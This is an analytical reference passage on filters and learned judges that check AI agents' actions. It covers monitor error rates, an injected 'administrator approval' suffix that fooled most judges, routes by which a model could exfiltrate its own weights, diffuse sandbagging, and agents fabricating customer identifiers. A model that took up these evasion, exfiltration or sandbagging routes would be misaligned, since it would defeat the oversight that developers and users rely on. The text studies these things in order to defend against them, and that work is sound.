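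A written standard affects a model's behavior only if the model has learned it. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. In its March article, OpenAI also warned that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This is the problem of the two agents and the lava, and writing down better values doesn't solve it.

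The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers don't have to reproduce human values in full, but they do have to know which inputs matter, and those may include situations too rare or too dangerous to test. Even good motivations may not be enough. Jilk argues that guaranteeing an agent's intentions does not guarantee outcomes. An assistant that wants to protect the firm's files could still cancel the backup service because it wrongly believes that the shared drive keeps copies.

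## What a learned judge adds, and what it costs

A manager who can't turn "cancel nothing the firm reasonably needs" into a fixed rule can ask a second model whether a particular cancellation is reasonable. Such a model, called a judge, estimates whether an action or a run breaks a requirement. Ray gives a simpler example, the rule that an assistant must never email personal data to an address outside an approved list. Ordinary code can look up the address, but no fixed rule can detect all personal data, because a first name and a street may identify somebody in one email but not in another.

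If a correct yes-or-no answer were always available, the rule would be a condition on a single action and a filter could enforce it exactly. A judge supplies an answer, which lets the manager state her rule, but the answer is sometimes wrong, so the filter will sometimes enforce the rule incorrectly.

### Missed violations and wrongful blocks

A judge usually gives each action a score, and the filter blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. For example, a judge might rate each of the assistant's emails high, medium or low. The miss rate is the share of violations that the filter allows, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks.

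| Score | Share of emails that break the rule | Share of other emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% |
| Medium | 25% | 18% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

If the filter blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 2% of acceptable emails. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 5% and blocks 20%. A manager who will accept missing 10% of violations can have the filter block every high-scoring email and a random 80% of the medium-scoring ones, which blocks 16.4% of acceptable emails.

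No other way of using these scores does better, which Ray derives from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. The lemma involves ranking the scores by how much more common each is among violations than among acceptable actions. Here a high score is 35 times as common among violations, a medium score about 1.4 times, and a low score only a sixteenth. The filter should block from the top of this ranking down until it reaches the permitted miss rate. Any other rule with the same miss rate blocks some lower-ranked emails in place of higher-ranked ones, so it stops more acceptable emails to catch as many violations.

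In general, the lowest possible false-block rate for a permitted miss rate β is

B(β) = min E₀[φ(I)], subject to 1 − E₁[φ(I)] ≤ β.

I is the information available to the filter, and φ(I) is the probability that the filter blocks the action. E₁ and E₀ are averages over violations and acceptable actions, respectively.

The minimum already covers every rule that uses I, including extra logic wrapped around the judge to rescale its score or compare it with a different threshold. Such a wrapper therefore can't do better than B(β). A wrapper helps only if it adds information, for example by having a second judge reread the email, which contains far more information than the first judge's score.

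More information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may be unable to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identically worded tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction from untrusted tool output, which the agent had no authority to follow. A judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance. When also given the context, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still ranked the pairs no better than chance, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%.

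### A guarantee that can become a total block

The manager doesn't know the percentages in the table above, so she has to choose a threshold from examples. Ray uses conformal calibration, which gives a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores:

1. Collect n actions that broke the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable probability δ that a run contains a missed violation, and the largest number of steps H in a run.
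3. Compute k = (n + 1)δ/H and round it down.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores. If k is zero, block everything.

With 99 examples, a target of 5% and a single step, k is 5. If the next violation is drawn the same way as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so the chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest example is at most 5%. For a run of H steps, dividing the target δ by H keeps the sum of the per-step risks within δ.

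The same 99 examples are too few for a run of 20 steps, because k is 0.25, which rounds down to zero. The guarantee still holds, but only because the filter blocks every action. The manager would need at least 399 examples to avoid this. She could instead calibrate on whole runs, using the lowest-scoring violation in each. This removes the factor H but requires future runs to resemble the collected ones.

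Even with enough examples, the guarantee covers only missed violations. If the judge gives many violations the same scores as ordinary work, meeting a strict target for missed violations requires a threshold so low that most ordinary work is blocked too. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, and it no longer holds if somebody changes how violations look to the judge. Ray tested this by appending a 16-token suffix to the text that judges read, claiming that an administrator had already given approval. With the threshold fixed, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The miss rate of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. For the other three judges, including two Claude models, the change could have been due to chance.

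### Twenty-three judges

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were users' tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray measured the probability that each judge scores a random attacker's goal higher than a random user's task, so guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

With a 5% target, calibration made all 23 judges block everything, because half of the 35 violations were too few to set a threshold. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the violations and blocked 78.0% of the acceptable instructions. The judges received each instruction without the conversation around it, and an attacker's goal, such as sending a payment, may look ordinary on its own. The results are therefore a poor estimate of what a judge with the full context could do, but they show that a low miss rate can require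 blocking most acceptable instructions when the judge has little information.

### When violations are rare

Most blocks can be mistakes even when the false-block rate is low. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 emails a month, of which 20 break the rule about personal data, and the judge has the error rates in the first table. The manager can have the judge check every email, or she can have ordinary code first let through the 9,000 that go to approved addresses, because those can't break the rule.

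| Emails the judge checks | Scores blocked | Violations caught, of 20 | Acceptable emails blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | High | 14 | about 200 | 6.5% |
| All 10,000 | High and medium | 19 | 1,996 | 0.9% |
| The 1,000 to other addresses | High | 14 | about 20 | 42% |
| The 1,000 to other addresses | High and medium | 19 | 196 | 8.8% |

If a person needs three minutes to review each block, reviewing takes about 100 hours a month in the second row and less than two in the third. The fixed rule makes the judge more useful without making it more accurate, as long as its error rates stay the same on the remaining emails. Reviewers who find that 99 of every 100 blocks are mistakes may also start approving the blocked emails without reading them.

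### Why unguarded logs mislead

A developer can't reliably estimate the effects of adding a learned judge from the logs of an agent that has no filter, because a block changes what the agent does next and those logs contain no blocks. The developer can use them only to check which past actions the judge would have blocked.

Ray proves the point with two imaginary agents that each take two steps. The first step is a violation with probability q. If the filter allows that step, both agents take a harmless second step. If the filter blocks it, agent A's second step is still harmless, but agent B tries a new violation with probability p. The judge in this example gives every action the same score, so it can't distinguish violations from harmless actions.

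Without a filter, the two agents produce identical logs, so no analysis of those logs could reveal that a filter preventing every violation would block more acceptable actions for B than for A. Such a filter has to block the first step of both. It can then allow A's second step but must block B's. The expected number of acceptable actions blocked is 1 − q for A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B. If q is 10% and p is 50%, that is 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B.

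Ray also reran a small agent on AgentDojo with and without judges checking its tool calls.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Runs with a successful attack | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

In 560 of the runs, which involved office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge. The smaller judge still blocked 85% of the calls in those runs, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

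In a second set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge to blocks that led the agent to take different actions. Gemma-2-9B had been among the better judges on the fixed list of instructions, but it did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds tested.

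### Judging each step

A judge that checks each action before it happens has to decide without knowing what follows. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model for this task. The training data includes runs that share the same beginning and then split, so that the agent takes a dangerous action in one branch and refuses it or finds a safe alternative in the others. The data also includes harmless uses of the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a payment tool, for example, as dangerous in itself.

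StepGuard correctly classified an average of 84.8% of single actions across two datasets, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. In a test that reported the two kinds of error separately, StepGuard wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe cases and missed 13.6% of unsafe ones. Among other guards, TS-Guard wrongly flagged only 5.6% of safe cases but missed 25.3% of unsafe ones, while AgentDoG wrongly flagged 73.5% of safe cases and missed 1.2% of unsafe ones.

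Zheng and colleagues then used StepGuard to guard a working agent on three benchmarks. For AgentHarm, which includes requests that are themselves malicious, the second column gives a score for harmful behavior.

| Benchmark | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% / 1.2% | 89.7% / 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% / 9.3% | 73.3% / 66.7% |
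| AgentHarm | 22.8% / 3.4% | 70.9% / 52.8% |

A judge that wrongly flagged a fifth of safe cases in testing did no measurable harm to tasks on AgentDojo. This is probably because test sets for judges contain many deliberately confusing cases, while most calls in ordinary work are easy to judge. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the test set as well as the judge, so a firm has to measure it on its own agent's work. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and the checks together took 7% of the total time on AgentDojo.

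### Judging the run so far

A judge that reads the history can recognise dangers that build up over several steps, but it also has to choose when to intervene. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on this choice with 1,139 simulated runs that all lead to harm. In each run, the first sign of danger appears at one turn and the harm becomes irreversible at a later one. The judge reads the run turn by turn and should stop it between those two turns, naming the right type of risk. In one run, the agent learns that some files are tagged as critical assets and later orders their deletion in bulk without confirmation.

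The best model, GPT-4o, did so in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of runs before any sign of danger and only 0.44% too late. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because Sun and colleagues had used it to mark the correct turns, although people checked the marks and agreed with 90.4% of them. Every run ended in harm, so the test can't measure how often a judge would stop a run that was going to end well. But the early stops suggest that the judge is reacting to something other than the danger.

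When the judge stopped a run too early, it was often reacting to particular words, which a keyword filter can do more cheaply. When the researchers replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from stopping too early to stopping at the right time in 115 runs. The open model QwQ-32B had stopped nearly as many runs too early, but it improved in only 27.

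### Judging finished runs

After a run ends, a judge has all the evidence but can no longer prevent anything, though it can still alert somebody or decide whether the agent may continue with other work. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found that a judge's verdict may not reflect what the judge has detected. They built pairs of runs with identical messages and actions that differed only in information missing from the description of the tool the agent called. The verdicts of three guard models separated these pairs no better than chance, but a simple linear measurement of the models' internal activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

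Jiao and Anderson therefore trained a small classifier, TACIT, on the internal activations of an unmodified language model. The score below is macro-F1, which averages performance on safe and unsafe runs, so a judge can't do well by flagging every run.

| Judge | Benchmarks also used to train TACIT | Benchmarks kept out of its training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best open guard tested | 62.3 | 61.1 |
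| TACIT | 86.2 | 65.7 |

TACIT's lead shrinks from 24 points to fewer than five on unfamiliar benchmarks. A firm that can't supply its own labeled runs should expect a lead closer to the smaller figure.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

Even an accurate judge only blocks actions, but the user wants a finished task. Dantas and colleagues found that blocking unsafe actions differs from completing tasks safely, and they call this the most consequential finding in their review. The main evidence is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models as airline and shop assistants in 2,970 episodes of τ-bench. In the strictest setup, the same model also acted as a verifier. It checked each proposed action against the company's rules and explained every rejection, and the agent could then revise its proposal.

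In the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals, but the number of tasks completed without any violation hardly changed.

| Agent and setting | Tasks completed without the verifier (safely) | Tasks completed with the verifier (safely) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
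| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

A verifier with a high interception rate can still leave runs unsafe, because one missed violation is enough. If an agent proposes ten violations and the verifier independently catches each with 94% probability, at least one gets through 46% of the time. The agents' most common violation was inventing an identifier. When a customer declined to give personal details, one agent without a verifier looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this and opened an account. Sah and colleagues suggest rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. A history monitor could enforce that rule without a judge.

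The verifier also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. But it didn't cause the low rates of safe completion, which were already near zero without it. The agents were small, and stronger ones may recover better from a rejection. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because nobody has replicated the figures. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. In one, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

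Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, four fixed rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from one rule about cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its blocks because the database contained everything needed to decide each case. Another of the four was right only 5% of the time, so fixed rules need the same checking as judges. On the tasks where any rule blocked a call, success rose from 13.8% to only 33.1%.

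### Which gaps a judge narrows

A learned judge helps most with combinations of actions within one run. It can assess whether the steps so far, taken together, go beyond what the user requested, without anyone having to list every bad sequence in advance. To assess steps spread across several accounts, it needs the same shared records as any other checker.

A judge can point out missing work, though the best existing model in the study of unfulfilled duties found only about half of it. In PASTABench, the models did worst on procedural safety gaps, where they both stopped the run in time and named the risk correctly in at most 32.6% of cases.

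Judges can also detect some manipulation, such as a guilt trip or a deadline that conflicts with the firm's records. But in cases like the shop owner's, the conversation may not contain the decisive facts. A judge can then rely only on what customers usually want, so it will be wrong about unusual customers.

A learned judge still can't detect leaks that show up only when someone compares runs, as the test with nine judges and the scheduling assistant illustrated. It also can't distinguish between two agents that have different goals but have behaved identically so far. Even a better judge would need a second run to detect the leak, and a situation in which the two agents would act differently to tell them apart.

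## Which catastrophic threat models step-by-step checking could address

A filter can prevent some harms that no rule describes if it blocks something they require. For example, a manager who can't write a rule against manipulation can still refuse to give an AI assistant an email account. Without one, the assistant can't write to customers, so it can't manipulate them. The same approach might work against much larger harms, such as a model helping somebody make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

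### Stating a harm and blocking a step

A necessary step is an event without which a given harm can't come about. If H is the set of runs that end in the harm, an event e is a necessary step when

∀σ ∈ H: e occurs in σ before the harm.

If every run in H includes a step e, a filter that detects and blocks e every time prevents the harm, even if nobody can say what else those runs have in common. For example, a fraud may need a bank transfer, a computer intrusion may need a network connection, and a plan to make a biological weapon may need an order from a laboratory supplier. Blocking all such steps is over-blocking, because most transfers, connections and orders are harmless.

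Taken literally, the definition counts almost every harm by an agent as preventable. An agent has to act to harm anyone, so a filter that blocks all actions blocks a necessary step. A rule should count only if the agent can still do most of the work people want from it. A rule that blocks email passes this test for an assistant that only pays invoices, but not for one that answers customers by email.

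A threat model is a specific account of who or what causes a harm and by which steps. Each route to the harm gets one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The proposed action and the current state show that the action is the harm | Deleting a company's only customer database |
| Block | No rule describes the harm, but a rule can forbid a step that the route needs and the agent can do without | Placing laboratory orders |
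| Neither | No rule can do either | Misleading a customer with a true message |

The verdicts also assume a filter that works, which requires three conditions:

1. Every relevant effect passes through the filter. If the agent persuades a person to place the order, the order doesn't.
2. Whoever runs the system wants the filter there. A criminal who runs a model on a private computer can simply delete it.
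3. The rules stay out of the agent's reach, which includes permitted actions that change what the rules allow.

### One harm, three routes

Suppose an AI company worries that a model could copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers outside the company's control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, mentions this danger as one reason to secure the weights. In a simplified version, the model has three routes:

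escape = (read ∧ upload) ∨ (read ∧ release) ∨ (persuade ∧ copy).

The model can read the weight files and either upload them or hide them in a software update that the company releases. It can also persuade an engineer to copy them. Suppose these routes succeed independently 40%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the model tries all three.

| What the company blocks | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
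| Uploads to unfamiliar addresses | 37% |
| The model's access to the weight files | 10% |
| The model's access, and copying by any one engineer alone | 1% |

Blocking uploads closes only one route. Blocking the model's access to the files works better because two routes depend on that step. But the harm doesn't require it, because an engineer can also read the files, and the model's filter doesn't check the engineer's actions.

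In the last row, the check applies to the files instead of the model. Anyone who wants to copy the files needs a second person to agree, so the model has to persuade two engineers. The 1% figure is calculated by assuming that the engineers decide independently, but in practice the first might vouch for the request to the second. Anthropic (2026) lists a similar measure, which requires several people to authorise access to weights, among the security controls it planned in 2024.

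The calculation also assumes that every route has been identified. A fourth route that nobody had considered would be open in every row of the table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the sufficiency of its threat modelling as a separate claim that needs its own argument, which is sensible because every conclusion about whether a route is blocked depends on that claim.

### Proving that the boundary holds

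*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes the best case for filters. It proves limits on what an agent can do to the outside world that hold regardless of the goals or capabilities of the model inside it. The paper compares these limits to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when the operators lose control.

The proof concerns the agentic framework, the ordinary software that receives a model's requests and carries them out. It works as follows:

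1. Replace the model with an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted types. The checking program, Dafny, then has to consider every action a model could ever request.
2. Write the policy as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before the request, a is the requested action, e is the effect that the framework produces and s′ is the state afterwards. A refusal counts as an event with no effect.
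3. Describe a simple abstract machine and prove that it obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
4. Prove that the framework and the abstract machine start in matching states, and that every step the framework can take matches a step of the abstract machine with the same action and a corresponding effect.
5. Prove that whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, the matching step of the framework does too.

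The guarantee holds for any sequence of actions a model might choose, and the proof is by induction. The framework and the abstract machine start in matching states, and if they match before a step, they match after it. The abstract machine never breaks the policy, so the framework doesn't either. Since the proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its actions, a smarter or more hostile model doesn't weaken the guarantee.

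Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, which would take experts a long time to write. Dafny accepted all the final proofs in four trials with two agents, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the software.

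One trial shows how a valid proof can provide no protection. Moon and Varshney normally hide the framework's code from the model that writes the safety condition, so that the model can't just describe what the code already does. In the comparison trials, they let it read the code. Their policy template had no field for one agent's important effects, and the model that could read the code left the nearest field empty. A condition on every entry in an empty list is always true, so the proof passed every check although nothing was monitoring those effects. The model that couldn't read the code put the effects in the nearest field, so the condition applied to them.

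### Do the gravest failures cross the boundary?

Moon and Varshney argue that the failures people fear most all require an outward action. These include unauthorised network traffic, stolen model weights, irreversible payments, destroyed files, altered databases, and tampering with monitoring or training systems. They say that if the framework offers no action that produces such an effect, the model cannot cause it through planning or deception.

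This is a strong argument for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that summarises documents doesn't need to make payments, so its framework can leave payments out. The guarantee also doesn't need the disputed world model in the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, because it covers only what leaves the framework and not what happens afterwards.

But a filter must also distinguish harmful outward actions from useful ones, or the agent has to do without that type of action. A payment to a swindler and a payment to the printer cross the same boundary in the same way. An agent that writes training code every day crosses the boundary with each change, and one of those changes may contain a subtle flaw. Moon and Varshney's policy is a condition on an action, its effect and the state, so it can express only what other rule filters can. The proof rules out faults in how the framework applies the policy,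 but the policy itself may still be incomplete.

The paper itself states most of these limits. The method doesn't cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, which depend on what a message means. It also doesn't cover effects that bypass the framework, such as direct network access or an operating system fault, and the formal model leaves out timing and hidden channels. The paper cites a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that had given attackers a way to gain extra privileges for nearly a decade, and therefore recommends running a verified framework inside a sandbox. If one of the permitted actions is to run any command, the guarantee covers little of what that command does.

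### Five lists of risks

Lists of catastrophic threat models differ on whether most of the threats resemble a stolen file or a misleading message. Five published lists are a reasonable starting point.

Over 100 experts produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises its eight risk areas in three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread deployment.

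The EU's Code of Practice helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that signatories who follow the Code comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must always assess four specified risks and also look for others.

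The remaining three lists come from companies. Google's framework covers four domains, and the company used it in October 2026 to assess a new model (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories.

| Inventory | Entries |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks; reliability; loss of control; labour market effects; human autonomy |
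| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| Google | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |

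OpenAI's list may change soon. In August, the company was reportedly rewriting its safety rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The existing framework still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Sources disagree on whether persuasion is one of OpenAI's risk categories. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists harmful persuasion among them, but OpenAI removed it when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm, and finds that reason unconvincing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements, includes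 harmful manipulation, and its four risk tiers match the EU's list.

These lists mostly describe what a model can do, while a filter is part of the system around the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to model providers, not to AI systems. Google starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, but then defines each threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. A filter can only block actions, so to judge whether it could address a threat, someone has to work out which actions would turn the capability into harm.

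### Gradual disempowerment

Two other widely discussed threat models have no entry of their own in the lists above. One comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power, breaking a rule or deceiving anyone.

The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason weakens if AI systems do most of the work and provide most of the revenue.

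Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which may make it easier to replace more people. At some point, people may no longer have enough influence to reverse the process. The result could be a catastrophe in which every step looks acceptable. The argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, and it would fail if people used their remaining power early enough to protect their position.

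A filter could catch almost nothing here. When the small firm gives its bookkeeping to the assistant, the invoices get paid correctly and the firm saves money. No single task or firm's decision is the harm. Replacing people is a necessary step in the process, but firms buy the assistant to do that, so the condition that the operator must want the filter is not met.

A law could require a person to sign every important decision, and a filter could easily check for the signature. But an official who signs 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 72 seconds for each and may have no practical way to disagree with them, so every decision could pass the check without the official having the influence the law was meant to protect.

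### Models that anyone can download

The other addition is the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's framework warns that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into it or deployed with it. A filter is among the easiest to remove because it is a separate program. An attacker can run the model without the filter, however good its rules are.

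Laboratory suppliers can still screen orders, and banks can still screen transfers, no matter which model the customer used, if any. Such a check may technically be a rule filter, since it uses only one order and the supplier's records, but it filters everyone's actions at one supplier or bank rather than all the actions of one agent. Screening orders protects only if every supplier does it, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Suppliers must also recognise dangerous orders, which takes knowledge of biology that a list of rules may capture poorly.

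### The verdicts

The five lists contain nine distinct threat models, and the two additions bring the total to eleven. The verdicts below are this reference's own classification, not the publishers'. Each row rates a filter on the agent itself and gives the best verdict among the main routes to the harm.

| Threat model | Best verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Block | A rule can stop an agent from ordering materials, but not a person who follows its advice |
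| Cyberattack | Block | A rule can limit which computers an agent reaches, but not what users do with code it writes |
| Loss of control | Block | A rule can keep weights and monitors out of reach, but subtle sabotage can pass as ordinary work |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Block | A rule can require approval for large training runs, but the company wants the progress |
| Unreliable systems | State | A rule can forbid destructive commands, but not wrong answers |
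| Influence and manipulation | Neither | The same message can inform one person and mislead another |
| Criminal use of generated content | Neither | The harm depends on what people do with a text or picture |
| Labour market effects | Neither | Each task may be useful, and the harm lies in the total |
| Loss of human autonomy | Neither | Dependence can grow out of many helpful answers |
| Gradual disempowerment | Neither | The operators want each step that leads to it |
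| Misuse of open-weight models | Neither | The user can remove the filter |

The first verdict is one of the most generous. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon covers systems that significantly help people with a basic technical education, and its threshold for novel types covers systems that can replace one of a small number of leading specialists. In both cases the model may supply only knowledge, while people do the physical work. Anthropic's planned protections rely largely on trained classifiers, along with access controls, searches for weaknesses and intelligence about attackers. A fixed rule can check whether a user is on a list of trusted researchers, but it can't determine whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

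Whether step-by-step checking could address cyberattacks depends on where the agent runs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access while developing its Astra model. Those restrictions block steps an attack needs as long as the agent works on OpenAI's computers. They don't help if a user asks for a program and runs it somewhere else, or if the model finds an unknown flaw just by reading published code.

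Step-by-step checking could also address only part of the loss-of-control threat. Anthropic is concerned about AI systems inside AI companies that could influence how their successors are trained, or distort the evidence about whether they are safe. A rule can deny an agent direct access to training settings, but it can't detect that the agent has designed an experiment to give a reassuring result. The contents of Anthropic's risk report also list "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. A filter can't prevent this because, as when an agent fails to do something required, there is no particular action to block.

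The same report separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, which matters for where to put the rules. If people can undo a change to a monitor's settings, checking the log the next day may be enough. Nobody can take back exfiltrated weights, so a filter that acts beforehand is more useful there, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.

Step-by-step checking seems even less able to address the threat from automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. If better methods and more computing power together made training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times (9²) more effective in a year. That gain would come from thousands of experiments, none of which would constitute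 the harm by itself. A company could require a person to approve every large training run, but it would presumably approve most of them, since it automated the research to make faster progress.

### Counting

There are two ways to count the threat models in the table that rules could address. One includes only those whose harm a rule can state, and the other adds those whose harm a rule can prevent by blocking a step. Each count is a range because most threat models have several routes to harm. The low end includes a threat model only if rules close every main route, and the high end includes it if they close at least one.

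If every main route has to be closed, no threat model in the table counts, even when blocked steps are included. If one closed route is enough, 1 of 11 threat models (9%) counts based only on harms that a rule can state, and 5 of 11 (45%) count when blocked steps count too.

The result of zero reflects a strict standard, under which a safeguard must close every route by itself. Few safeguards do, so a learned judge might score no better. The high end is lenient because it gives credit for closing some routes even if the agent can escape by another.

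The verdicts on weapons and AI research are the most doubtful. For weapons, the published accounts mostly describe a model that helps people, not an agent that orders its own materials. For AI research, approval of training runs conflicts with what the company wants. The last column below lists both as "Neither".

| Inventory | Entries | At least one route stated or blocked | Without the two doubtful verdicts |
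|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| EU Code of Practice | 4 | 3 (75%) | 2 (50%) |
| Google | 4 | 3 (75%) | 2 (50%) |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 (100%) | 1 (25%) |
| Combined list | 11 | 5 (45%) | 3 (27%) |

Anthropic's share changes most because its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so one verdict covers half of its list. Restoring persuasion to OpenAI's list would lower its figures from 100% to 75% and from 33% to 25%. Google combines AI research with misalignment. Listing them separately would give it five entries and change its last column from 2 of 4 to 2 of 5.

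The stricter counting rule is also disputed, because one could treat an unauthorised connection to somebody's computer as the harm itself rather than a step towards it. Cyberattack would then move from "Block" to "State", raising the top of that range from 9% to 18%.

Changing the list has an even larger effect than changing the verdicts. All six failures that Moon and Varshney name would count if closing one route is enough, because they selected failures that cross the boundary of a software system. The International AI Safety Report covers society as a whole, and its list includes labour markets and autonomy. Some of its entries are also less severe than the harms Anthropic's policy calls catastrophic, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A list limited to catastrophes would leave out many cases of fraud and unreliable software, including the only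 harm in the table that can be expressed in a rule.

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of catastrophic threat models that action-level rules could address. Moon and Varshney argue from examples and give no percentage. In its risk report, Anthropic judges how far its safeguards would reduce catastrophic harm, but it uses phrases such as "likely" and "somewhat likely" and considers monitoring, sandboxes, code review and classifiers together. Those judgements can't show how much fixed rules contribute.

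### Categories and risk

Even an agreed count would not show how much risk filters remove. For that, each threat model i needs a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period without filters, and a fraction rᵢ by which filters would reduce it. If the probabilities are small and the threat models don't overlap, the share of the risk removed is approximately

Σ pᵢrᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

Suppose there are four threat models, three with a probability of 0.1% each and a fourth with a probability of 1.7%, for a total of 2%. Filters that remove 90% of the risk from the first three address 75% of the threat models but only 13.5% of the total risk. Filters that remove 90% of the risk from the fourth alone address 25% of the threat models and 76.5% of the total risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for the real threat models. A fuller calculation would also weigh how bad each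 catastrophe would be.

The threat categories also overlap. Anthropic expects that automated AI research could make the other threats on its list develop very quickly, and Google calls research capabilities a risk factor for several paths to severe harm. A gap in a filter's coverage of AI research can therefore increase the risk in categories where the filter seems to work well. By contrast, a rule that protects model weights may reduce several risks at once, because a thief could use stolen weights to carry out an intrusion, develop a weapon or do further research.

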